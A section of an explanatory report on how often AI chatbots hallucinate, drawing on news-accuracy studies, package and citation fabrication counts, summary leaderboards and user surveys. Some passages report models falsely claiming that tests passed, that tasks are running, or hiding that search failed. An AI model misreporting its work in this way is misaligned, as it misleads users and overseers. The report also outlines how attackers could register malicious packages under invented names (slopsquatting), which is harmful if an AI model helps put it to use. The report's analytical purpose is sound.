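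The journalists found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of answers. This figure made most headlines, but it includes sourcing problems and other faults, so it isn't a hallucination rate. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had hallucinated details or outdated information. The 20% figure is the closest to what most people mean by hallucination, though an outdated fact may come from an old page that the model reported faithfully. When minor problems are included, 81% of answers had some kind of issue, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

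Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Its rate of factual errors may therefore have been much closer to that of the other assistants.

Part of the study repeated a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The second-round share was about a third for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and about half for Gemini. The BBC-only comparison is better evidence of a trend than the study's overall 45%, which comes from many more broadcasters and languages. Comparing that 45% with the BBC's original 51% would show a drop of 6 points instead of 14.

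The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because chatbots can draw audiences away from their news services, and the EBU's press release called on regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism (EBU, 2025). This interest could make the journalists strict about attribution, but it would not easily explain an improvement between the rounds. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Without another round, its figures cover only the assistants of 2025, not the newer models that OpenAI and Google released in 2026.

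### Answers that change from day to day

A single round of testing can miss errors that come and go. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff read the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

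Many answers were reliable, and none of the chatbots repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A few answers changed in important ways from one day to another, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

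An answer that is correct for England can be wrong for a reader in Scotland, so failing to say where it applies matters as much as inventing a fact. A model may give an outdated figure because it did not search or because it found an old page. Either way, a user whose benefits or right to vote depend on the rule gets the wrong information.

Day-to-day changes in a chatbot's answers also make a single check less reliable. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of days, and each day's result is independent. Over 70 days, it would be wrong on about 14. If a user asked on two different days, there would be a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of getting one right answer and one wrong one. A tester who asked only once would miss this variation.

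Full Fact chose its 22 questions for their public importance, and they are too few to estimate how often chatbots make errors in general. The report is the first in a series planned over the following year. Later rounds could show a trend if Full Fact keeps the same questions and scoring, and updates its benchmark answers when the rules change.

### When search fails and the model does not say so

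A search tool can also be unavailable, in which case the model has to answer from memory or tell the user that it can't look the answer up. In a test described in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final message fails to acknowledge the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

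This is a large improvement in honesty about the tool, but OpenAI did not grade whether the answers were true. A model that guessed correctly would still fail if it did not admit that it had not searched. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions it adds in its own products to discourage this kind of deception, so ChatGPT users may encounter it less often than the test suggests.

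The omission matters because the user may expect the accuracy of an answer based on search but get an answer produced without it. Citations do not prove that the model searched. In HalluHard, models without search still supplied sources when told to, and many were missing or wrong.

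## Have errors fallen in citations, code and document summaries?

The evidence is mixed. In April 2026, five newer models named software packages that did not exist about as often as the better commercial models of 2024. On short document summaries, Anthropic's and Google's models made far fewer errors by 2025, while OpenAI's had made few to begin with. Invented references have multiplied in research papers and court filings, but more people now use AI to write both, so the counts do not show whether models invent references more often.

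### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes a program also names the packages the program needs, and some of those packages do not exist.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented software packages. Commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. In April 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same set of nearly 40,000 prompts, giving each model every prompt once, without search.

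| Model | Invented packages (% of packages named) | Responses with an invented package (%) | Responses with no usable code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.5 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in another because it often declined or returned no code. When it did write code, about 3.1% of its responses contained an invented package, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

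By the first measure, all five models score between GPT-4 Turbo and the 2024 average for commercial models. But the comparison provides little evidence about the best models of 2026, because most of the five were not flagships. GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 are small models, Sonnet 4.6 ranks below Anthropic's Opus models, and Google had already released Gemini 3 when Churilov tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4-mini also ran at minimal reasoning effort, and the two Claude models ran without extended reasoning. A larger model would not necessarily do better, since Haiku invented fewer packages than Sonnet.

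Other differences between the two studies favour the newer models. Churilov checked each name against the live registries and stopped counting some correct code as an error. For example, a Python program loads the package scikit-learn under the name "sklearn", so a checker that looks only for a package called "sklearn" could wrongly report an error. Such corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and without them the range would have been 4.6% to 6.1%. If the 2024 figures include similar mistakes, the older models were better than their published rates suggest. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

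Open models show the largest apparent improvement, but the comparison is between a group average of 21.7% and the 4.8% rate of one leading model, DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov warns that smaller open models may still have rates like those of 2024.

The five models together invented packages less often on ordinary programming questions than they did overall. On questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, they invented 2.3% to 3.1% of the packages they named, depending on the question set. On questions written by a language model, they invented 4.8% to 5.4%.

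### Why an invented package name is a security risk

An invented package usually causes an obvious error when the programmer tries to install it, because the registry has nothing by that name. A coding agent that runs the installation itself can read the error message and correct the code.

This safeguard fails if somebody has registered the name. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note which packages it invents, and upload malicious code under one of those names. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new user's first upload. If the model later suggests that package to someone who installs it, the attacker's code runs on their computer. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

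The attack depends on models repeating the same invented names, and all five models had 104 invented names in common. The registries' rules would stop outsiders from registering some of these. Churilov estimates that finding such names on a similar scale would cost about $1,160.

There is little evidence so far that attackers are doing this on a large scale. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register names to keep them from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A developer who checks only that a package exists would miss the most dangerous cases, in which an attacker has already registered the name.

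### False reports about coding work

A model can also write working code and then make false statements about it. It might report that all the tests passed when it never ran them, or that a task is still running in the background when nothing is.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI measures how often a model's final message misrepresents its coding work in this way. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as Astra. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT use had already shown a fall from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

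The fourfold difference is good evidence that Astra reports its work more honestly under pressure, but it does not show how often either model misleads a programmer in normal use. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke false reports. It also left out its usual instructions against them, as it did in its test with a broken search tool. A developer can check many such reports by running the code's tests or reading the log of what the model did.

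### Summarising a supplied document

Document summaries have a longer series of results. Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and summarising documents, has published a leaderboard since 2023. It gives each model a set of texts and asks for summaries that use only the facts in them. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its source. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. This is a response-level rate, since one unsupported detail can be enough to fail a whole summary.

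Until late 2025, Vectara used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and calculated the rates on the 831 that every model had summarised. The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* allows a comparison of models from different years on the same documents:

| Developer | Model from 2024 | Hallucinated summaries (%) | Model from 2025 | Hallucinated summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
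| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 1.5 | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 10.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June preview | 2.6 |

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is about one summary in 831, which is too small to be meaningful. Most of Anthropic's improvement came in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 4.6%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate among the three developers' models, at 0.7%.

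By then the best models scored so similarly that the test could hardly distinguish them. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 new ones on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. They are up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) long, and about half are complex, such as a passage from a technical manual about how an electronic device starts up.

Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the lowest rate in Vectara's announcement, at 3.3%.

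Grok 4 scored 4.8% on the old documents, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 2.4%. Months later, both scored above 10% on the new documents, although the models had not become worse.

Length alone could produce a rise of this size. If a model adds an unsupported detail once in every 500 claims, and its errors are independent, about 1.6% of its eight-claim summaries would contain an error, compared with 9.5% of its 50-claim summaries. On the old test, most models' summaries averaged between 60 and 110 words. The new instructions allow a summary of up to a fifth of the document's length, or 1,000 words for a 5,000-word document. Complexity also matters, because Vectara found higher rates on complex documents than on simple ones.

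Stanford HAI seems to have missed this change in its 2026 index. It reports rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the top 15 models, compared with 1.3% to 2.9% for the top models a year earlier, and attributes the difference to a different set of models. It describes the documents as the old news articles, but its figure of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matches the new test. The model had scored 2.9% on the old one. The small model Qwen3-14B is listed at 5.4%, after scoring 2.2% on the old test. The apparent rise therefore comes at least partly from the harder documents.

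Changing the classifier can also alter the results. In November 2023, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed rates of 3.0% for GPT-4 and 5.6% for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. With a later classifier, GPT-4's rate was 1.8% and Llama's was 11.3%. The average length of each model's summaries was the same to a tenth of a word in both editions, so Vectara had almost certainly scored the same summaries again.

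Vectara also sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It keeps the new documents private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

### Do reasoning models write worse summaries?

Some do, but more reasoning does not always make summaries worse. Vectara's old test included several models in versions that reasoned more or less:

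| Model | Less or no reasoning (%) | More reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.9 (minimal effort) | 1.4 (high effort) |
| o4-mini | 6.8 (low effort) | 5.1 (high effort) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 1.8 (experimental thinking version) |
| DeepSeek | 3.9 (V3) | 14.3 (R1) |

The first three rows are the best evidence about reasoning itself, because they compare settings of the same model. More reasoning helped GPT-5 considerably and made no real difference to Claude. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are separate models, so R1's high rate could come from its training. Longer summaries can't explain it, because R1's were slightly shorter on average than V3's.

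On the new documents, many of the best-known reasoning models did worse than smaller, simpler ones. This may be because reasoning models draw conclusions that the documents don't state. If a document gives sales of 40 in one year and 60 in the next, a model might write that sales rose by half. That is true, but Vectara tells models not to infer anything, and the classifier might mark it as unsupported. The announcement does not compare reasoning settings on the new documents, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from such inferences rather than from differences in training or size.

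### How often do models invent references?

The clearest comparison of references between model generations predates 2024. Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites this as proof that a newer generation can improve. It also notes that the invented references often attached real authors' names to fictitious titles, so recognising an author doesn't guarantee that the paper exists.

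Later studies used different tasks, and their results vary too much to form a trend. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), GPT-4 invented 28.6% of references in a test based on medical reviews. In another test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had to supply the references missing from 166 machine-learning papers, and only 64% to 68% of their suggestions existed. GPT-4 therefore invented between 18% and about a third of its references, depending on the task.

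How often models invent references also depends on the subject of the question. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a test in which four models invented more than 80% of their references when the prompts concerned lower-income countries. A student writing about health policy in Malawi might therefore get many more invented references than one writing about the United States.

Web search has probably reduced invented references more than any change in the models' memory, since it cut missing or wrong sources by about four-fifths on HalluHard's research questions. But even a low rate is a problem in professional work, where one invented reference can discredit a whole document. If each of 40 references has an independent 1% chance of being invented, about a third of such documents will contain at least one. Benchmarks of professional work can account for this by giving no credit to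 a document with a material hallucination, so a model could fail a third of the tasks even if 99% of its references were real.

### Invented references in published papers

Published papers contain far more invented references than they did a few years ago. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study by Topaz and colleagues of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found an invented reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

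The increase has been just as steep among researchers who study language models. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist. The share of papers with such a citation rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. More than 100 of these papers were accepted to the main programme or companion volume of one conference, EMNLP 2025.

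*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The 17 came from only seven publications, so a few careless authors can change the total considerably. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found a similar concentration in an audit of 50 AI survey papers, where four papers contained all 13 invented references and one of the four contained seven.

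The totals also depend on how researchers look for errors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a manual check confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates from several conferences and journals. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* shows that a search can also miss errors. Its first version failed to extract any references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 turned out to contain nine of the 13 invented references.

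Even so, detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase in papers. Sakai and colleagues checked both years in the same study, and a tenfold rise is much larger than any plausible difference in detection between the two years. Dividing by the number of papers also accounts for conference growth. It remains uncertain how many authors used a model to prepare their references. If that number grew more than tenfold, the share of affected papers could rise even while models invented fewer references per use.

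### Court filings and the missing denominator

The same problem is worse for court filings, because the best-known figure is a running total. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions about AI-generated material in court. A case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, usually an invented case but sometimes a false quotation or argument. The database includes cases involving lawyers and people representing themselves. *AI Hallucination Cases* states that the database does not try to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

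Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, counted 116 cases from 12 countries in the database in May 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI. Treating the full total as American overstates the US figure by almost half.

The table combines these October figures with Charlotin's own count from May 2026 and two earlier ones from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

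| Date | Total cases | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total has kept rising, but the pace of additions levelled off in 2026. According to freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing*, which gives a total of 1,633 for late June, the maintainers can't keep up with new cases. The steady pace may therefore reflect how many decisions they can process, rather than how many courts issue.

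The number of recorded cases depends on three quantities:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing an invention × share that a court identifies and the database records

Suppose lawyers and litigants submit 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, and 4% contain an invented case. If a quarter of those 400 faulty filings reach the database, it gains 100 entries. The next year there are 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 1% contain an invented case. If half of those 1,000 faulty filings reach the database, it gains 500 entries. That is five times as many as the year before, although each filing is only a quarter as likely to contain an invented case.

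The same 500 cases could also result from a higher error rate across fewer AI-assisted filings. Without an estimate of how many filings involved AI and how many fabrications went undetected, the count does not show whether models are getting better or worse.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because in that case people should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a reasonable point, but courts rarely go back over the citations in closed cases. If judges and opposing lawyers become more suspicious, they will mostly find errors in new filings. Detection could therefore have improved a great deal without adding many old cases.

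The database is also slow to reflect new models. A court may rule months after a party submits a filing, and the party may have used a free or outdated chatbot. A decision from October 2026 can easily concern text that a 2025 model wrote. To measure the error rate itself, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings known to involve AI, and repeat this each year.

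## How often do users say they meet errors?

In August 2025, about half of the Americans who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, and about a fifth said they rarely or never did. A single survey can't show whether users meet fewer errors than in 2024. Two American polls have each repeated a question about AI, but the questions were about trust rather than errors. One shows distrust falling since 2024, and the other shows almost no change since 2025.

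### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Surveys can cover whether people have ever met an error, how often they meet one, whether errors bother them, or whether they trust the product. One person's answers to these questions can seem to conflict. For example, an accountant who uses a chatbot every day might have caught it inventing a tax rule in March and noticed no errors since. She corrected that error in a minute and thought little of it, but she still checks all the chatbot's answers about tax. Researchers could count her as a satisfied user or a sceptic, depending on which question they asked.

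Asking users whether they have ever met an error is a poor way to track progress, because the share who say yes tends to rise as people use chatbots more, even if the models improve. If a user notices an error in one answer in 1,000, the chance of having noticed at least one after 2,000 answers is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%.

BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reports a survey by ChatOn, a chatbot vendor, in which 36% of respondents said they had encountered outdated information and 33% contradictions. These are percentages of respondents, so they do not measure how many answers were faulty.

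### How often people see inaccurate news

Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* provides the most direct evidence on frequency, from a survey of 5,153 US adults from 18 to 24 August 2025. Pew asked the 25% who got news from chatbots at least rarely how often they came across chatbot news "that you think is inaccurate" (questionnaire, Pew Research Center, 2025).

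| Answer | Share of people who get news from chatbots (%) |
|---|---|
| Extremely often or often | 16 |
| Sometimes | About 33 |
| Rarely or never | 22 |
| Not sure | 29 |

Excluding survey respondents who weren't sure, about 69% said they saw inaccurate news at least sometimes, and 31% said they rarely or never did.

The responses depend heavily on how much news people get from chatbots. Most respondents rarely got news this way, so they had few chances to see an error. The response options are also vague, so someone who finds one error in 50 chatbot answers might reasonably choose either "sometimes" or "rarely". A diary in which users logged every chatbot answer and every error they noticed would give an actual rate.

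In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 42% of all US adults said they often or extremely often came across inaccurate news from any source, while 16% of people who get news from chatbots said this about chatbot news. This difference doesn't show that chatbots are more accurate than other sources, because most people see far more news elsewhere.

Among people who got news from chatbots, 59% of adults under 30 said they saw inaccurate news at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults use chatbots more, which gives them more chances to see errors, and they may also be better at spotting them. Chatbots are unlikely to give younger adults worse answers.

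The survey took place less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, so most of the experiences people reported probably involved older models. It also covered only news, where an answer can become outdated within hours. People who use chatbots mainly to edit text or plan meals might report far fewer errors.

### What 81,000 Claude users said

Anthropic collected a much larger set of user reports in December 2025. Over one week it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was the most common concern, ahead of jobs and the economy. Participants talked about AI products in general, not only Claude.

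The results include three percentages for unreliability, and each has a different meaning:

- 27% raised it as a concern when the interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value".
- 37% said at some point in the interview that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions.
- 29% said this and had seen the problem first-hand. The other 8% only expected it.

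The share of users who had ever met an error is probably much higher than 29%. The interviewer's set questions were about hopes and fears, so a person who had met many errors but talked about job losses would not count. But "unreliability" includes the time people spend checking answers as well as hallucinations, and "first-hand" includes seeing a problem happen to somebody else.

Anthropic also compared the harms people described with matching benefits. Unreliability was the only harm that more people mentioned than its matching benefit, better decision-making (22%). This was true even though the participants were active users who had found AI worth keeping, a group that would mostly exclude people who had given up on chatbots because of errors.

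Nearly half of the lawyers said they had encountered AI unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions. So many lawyers may have noticed errors partly because they have to look up a case before citing it, and the other side may look it up too, while few people check a chatbot's explanation of how volcanoes form.

### Do errors outweigh the benefits?

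Most users do not seem to think that chatbots make them less informed. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether chatbots helped or hurt how informed they were (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About 30% said that chatbots helped and 5% said that they hurt. Roughly half of all adults did not use chatbots, so among users the shares were about 60% and 10%.

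These answers suggest that the errors people notice are rarely bad enough to outweigh what they gain from chatbots. They can't establish that chatbots make people better informed, since a person who believes a false answer will also feel informed. The survey also leaves out people who were put off chatbots before using them. Adults who didn't use chatbots gave concern about accuracy as one of their main reasons, after lack of interest.

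### Is trust rising?

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked US adults in 2024 and 2026 how confident they were that information from AI chatbots or search results was reliable and factual. Fortune (2024) reported that about two-thirds were not very or not at all confident. By summer 2026, that share had fallen to 49%, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

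Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people in April 2025 and March 2026 how much of the time they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI", and the answers hardly changed.

| Poll | Date | Low trust (%) | High trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | July–Aug 2024 | About 67 | – |
| AP-NORC | July–Aug 2026 | 49 | 9 |
| Quinnipiac | April 2025 | 75 | 22 |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | 76 | 21 |

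For AP-NORC, "low trust" means not very or not at all confident, and "high trust" means extremely or very confident. For Quinnipiac, "low trust" means trusting AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and "high trust" means most or almost all of the time.

The fall in AP-NORC's figure is too large to be sampling error. Each of its polls had just over 1,000 respondents, and the 2026 poll had a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points, which implies a margin of about 6 points for the difference. AP-NORC and Quinnipiac may both be right, because AP-NORC's polls cover a longer period. Trust could have risen before April 2025 or after March 2026, outside the period Quinnipiac covered. The questions also differ, and someone who moves from "not very confident" to "somewhat confident" might still tell Quinnipiac that they trust AI only some of the time.

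Even a clear rise in trust would be weak evidence that people meet fewer errors. Both polls include adults who have never used a chatbot and whose opinion may come from the news or from friends. Trust can also rise because people get used to a product, and AP-NORC (2026) found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% of adults over the same two years. But greater use does not necessarily bring greater trust. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% while trust stayed flat.

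Some trust measures have little to do with accuracy. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, uses tracking data on whether people trust an AI brand to do the right thing. A privacy scandal could lower a brand's score even if its AI made no more errors than before.

Users also trust chatbots much more than the general public does. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news audiences in many countries every year. According to Press Gazette, a fifth of people worldwide said in its 2026 report that they trusted answers from AI chatbots, and only 6% did in the UK. Among people who used AI for news, 44% trusted them, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Good experiences could explain this difference, but people who distrust chatbots also tend not to use them, which could explain it too.

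Users are more cautious about health information. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* surveyed more than 5,500 US adults from October to December 2025 and asked how much they "trust or distrust the accuracy of health information and advice" from AI. Gallup reports that only 4% of those who used AI for health information strongly trusted it. Strong trust is a demanding standard, though, and a person who somewhat trusts a chatbot may still act on its advice.

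In a June 2026 study by KFF, a health policy organisation, 56% of people who consulted chatbots about health at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false, Good Morning America reported. Among all adults in AP-NORC's 2026 poll, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI information was accurate. Regular users may have more practice at checking, or may just be more confident.

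### Individual accounts

Individual accounts can't give an error rate, but they show how much a user's experience depends on the task. Jim Duggan, who runs a carbon removal credit business in Alabama, told Fortune in 2024 that he used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would not ask it about the presidential election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said. Duggan could use a chatbot every day and meet few hallucinations, because he knows the facts that belong in his emails and doesn't ask questions where he expects errors.

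*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a serious error on a task that looks just as routine. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, an academic, asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had written. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a study of poems that community groups in Manchester and Bristol wrote about environmental change, and it did not examine memory. The summary also gave the wrong year.

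Illingworth says he caught the error only because the paper was his own, and that with someone else's paper he would have thought Claude had worked well. He now asks for the original source every time, which he says takes about two minutes. His case shows that a leading developer's model could still invent a finding in spring 2026, but it doesn't show how many of his other summaries were correct. It also matters what Claude was given, since it may have had only the paper's title and answered from memory.

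The people Anthropic interviewed gave strong accounts of both AI's help and its errors. An American freelancer said Claude had helped them reach the right diagnosis after more than nine years of misdiagnosis. A researcher described being caught in "a large, slow hallucination", a series of confident and consistent answers whose subtle errors built on each other. Neither account includes how often the person met errors. Users may overlook many small mistakes after one life-changing answer, or become suspicious of everything after one bad experience.

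### App reviews and complaint buttons

App reviews record what users say without a pollster's prompting. *My AI is Lying to Me*, published by Massenon, Gambo and colleagues in August 2025, draws on about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between January 2022 and December 2024. The researchers found about 350,000 reviews that contained words related to AI, then narrowed these to about 20,000 that contained phrases such as "made up" or "wrong info". Two researchers read 1,000 of the 20,000 and confirmed that 350 reported a hallucination.

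Massenon and colleagues put the prevalence at 1.75%, which is 350 divided by 20,000. But this counts the 19,000 unread reviews as if none of them reported a hallucination. Among the reviews the researchers read, the share was 35%. An algorithm had ranked the reviews and picked the most promising 1,000, according to one part of the paper, so the share among all 20,000 was probably somewhere between the two figures. (Another part describes a random sample, and the paper also gives the algorithm's precision as 65%, which conflicts with the 35% confirmed.)

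The study also defines hallucination broadly. Factual errors made up 38% of the confirmed reports and invented information 15%. Much of the rest concerned irrelevant or meaningless replies, endless repetition, and pictures of people with extra hands. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of risks reported by chatbot users, has a similar problem. It places 58% of the reported risks under validity and reliability, a category that includes misunderstood requests as well as false statements.

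Neither percentage measures how often answers contain errors. A person may write one review after reading hundreds of answers, and most people never write one. Those who do report hallucinations tend to be unhappy, and their reviews averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting a hallucination. The data leave out anyone who noticed a wrong date but didn't think it worth reporting.

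Complaint buttons inside chatbots have the same limits. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers in a month and 5% contain an error. If users notice a tenth of those 50,000 errors and report one in 50 of those they notice, the developer receives 100 complaints. Suppose that a year later the error rate has halved, but users notice a fifth of the errors because the chatbot now shows its sources more clearly. The developer still receives 100 complaints per million answers.

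Complaints can also be mistaken, because a user may report a correct answer that contradicts their beliefs. Complaints are more useful for learning which kinds of error people notice and for collecting hard cases, as OpenAI does for its user-flagged tests. A sudden jump in complaints just after an update is also a good reason to investigate, if the number of users and the design of the feedback button haven't changed.

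## Why can users notice few errors when tests find many?

Many requests to a chatbot do not ask for facts, everyday questions are usually easier than test questions, and readers miss many errors. Together, these can mean that users notice only occasional errors from a model that has a high error rate on a test. Usage data show fairly well what people ask for, but it is much less certain how many errors they miss, because most experiments record whether people follow a wrong answer, not whether they realise it is wrong.

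### A worked example

The number of errors a person notices is a product of four quantities:

noticed errors = prompts × share that ask for checkable facts × response-level rate × noticing rate

The noticing rate is the share of errors shown to a user that the user recognises as errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone sends a chatbot 100 prompts a week and 40% of them ask for checkable facts. If 5% of the answers to those prompts contain an error, the chatbot gives two faulty answers a week (100 × 0.4 × 0.05). If the person notices one error in five, they notice one every two and a half weeks, or one per 250 prompts.

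With an error rate of 20%, the same person gets eight faulty answers a week and notices 1.6, or about one every four days. If errors are independent, the chance of noticing at least one in a week is about 80% at the higher error rate and 33% at the lower one. Someone who switched to the better model could reasonably feel that hallucinations had almost stopped while still getting two faulty answers a week.

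The person could have the same experience even if the model had not improved. If the error rate stayed at 20% but the share of errors the person noticed fell from 20% to 5%, noticed errors would also drop to 0.4 a week.

The example also shows how a model can do poorly on a test while its user notices few errors. GPT-5.5 answered 37% of AA-Omniscience questions incorrectly, while this person notices an error in 0.4% of prompts, about 90 times less often. Three factors would multiply together to produce this gap. Easier questions and web search would reduce the error rate from 37% to 5%, a factor of about 7. Missed errors would contribute a factor of 5, and requests that don't involve facts a factor of 2.5.

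The two error rates are similar to OpenAI's results for ChatGPT prompts in August 2025, when 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's contained a major false claim. But OpenAI used representative prompts, which presumably included some that did not ask for facts, so multiplying its rates by 40% would discount such prompts twice. Without that multiplication, the person would notice about four errors a week with GPT-4o and one with gpt-5-thinking.

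### How many requests ask for facts?

OpenAI sorts messages from individual ChatGPT accounts into "asking" for information or advice, "doing" a task such as editing an email, and "expressing" feelings or views. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's global shares as 42.1% asking, 39.8% doing and 18.1% expressing.

None of these categories matches requests for checkable facts. Someone asking how to cheer up a friend wants advice, and someone asking for a market report wants a document full of facts. *How2Everything* (2026) cites earlier OpenAI data in which a narrower category, requests for specific information, made up 18.3% of ChatGPT use. If 18.3% of prompts asked for facts, the person in the worked example would notice one error in about 550 prompts instead of 250.

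The mix of prompts also varies between products and users. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real conversations, 63.3% of requests to the search-based chatbot Perplexity sought information, compared with 34.2% for ChatGPT. Ma and colleagues studied 37,845 Australian conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. Of these, 13.9% were classed as asking and 74.8% as doing. If 63% of one person's prompts ask for facts and 14% of another's do, with the other inputs unchanged, the first person would notice an error about every 160 prompts and the second about every 700.

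Some uses also make errors easier to control. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study based on users' own accounts, had the model shorten or rearrange text they had written. The model can still distort a sentence in such cases, but the user knows the intended meaning.

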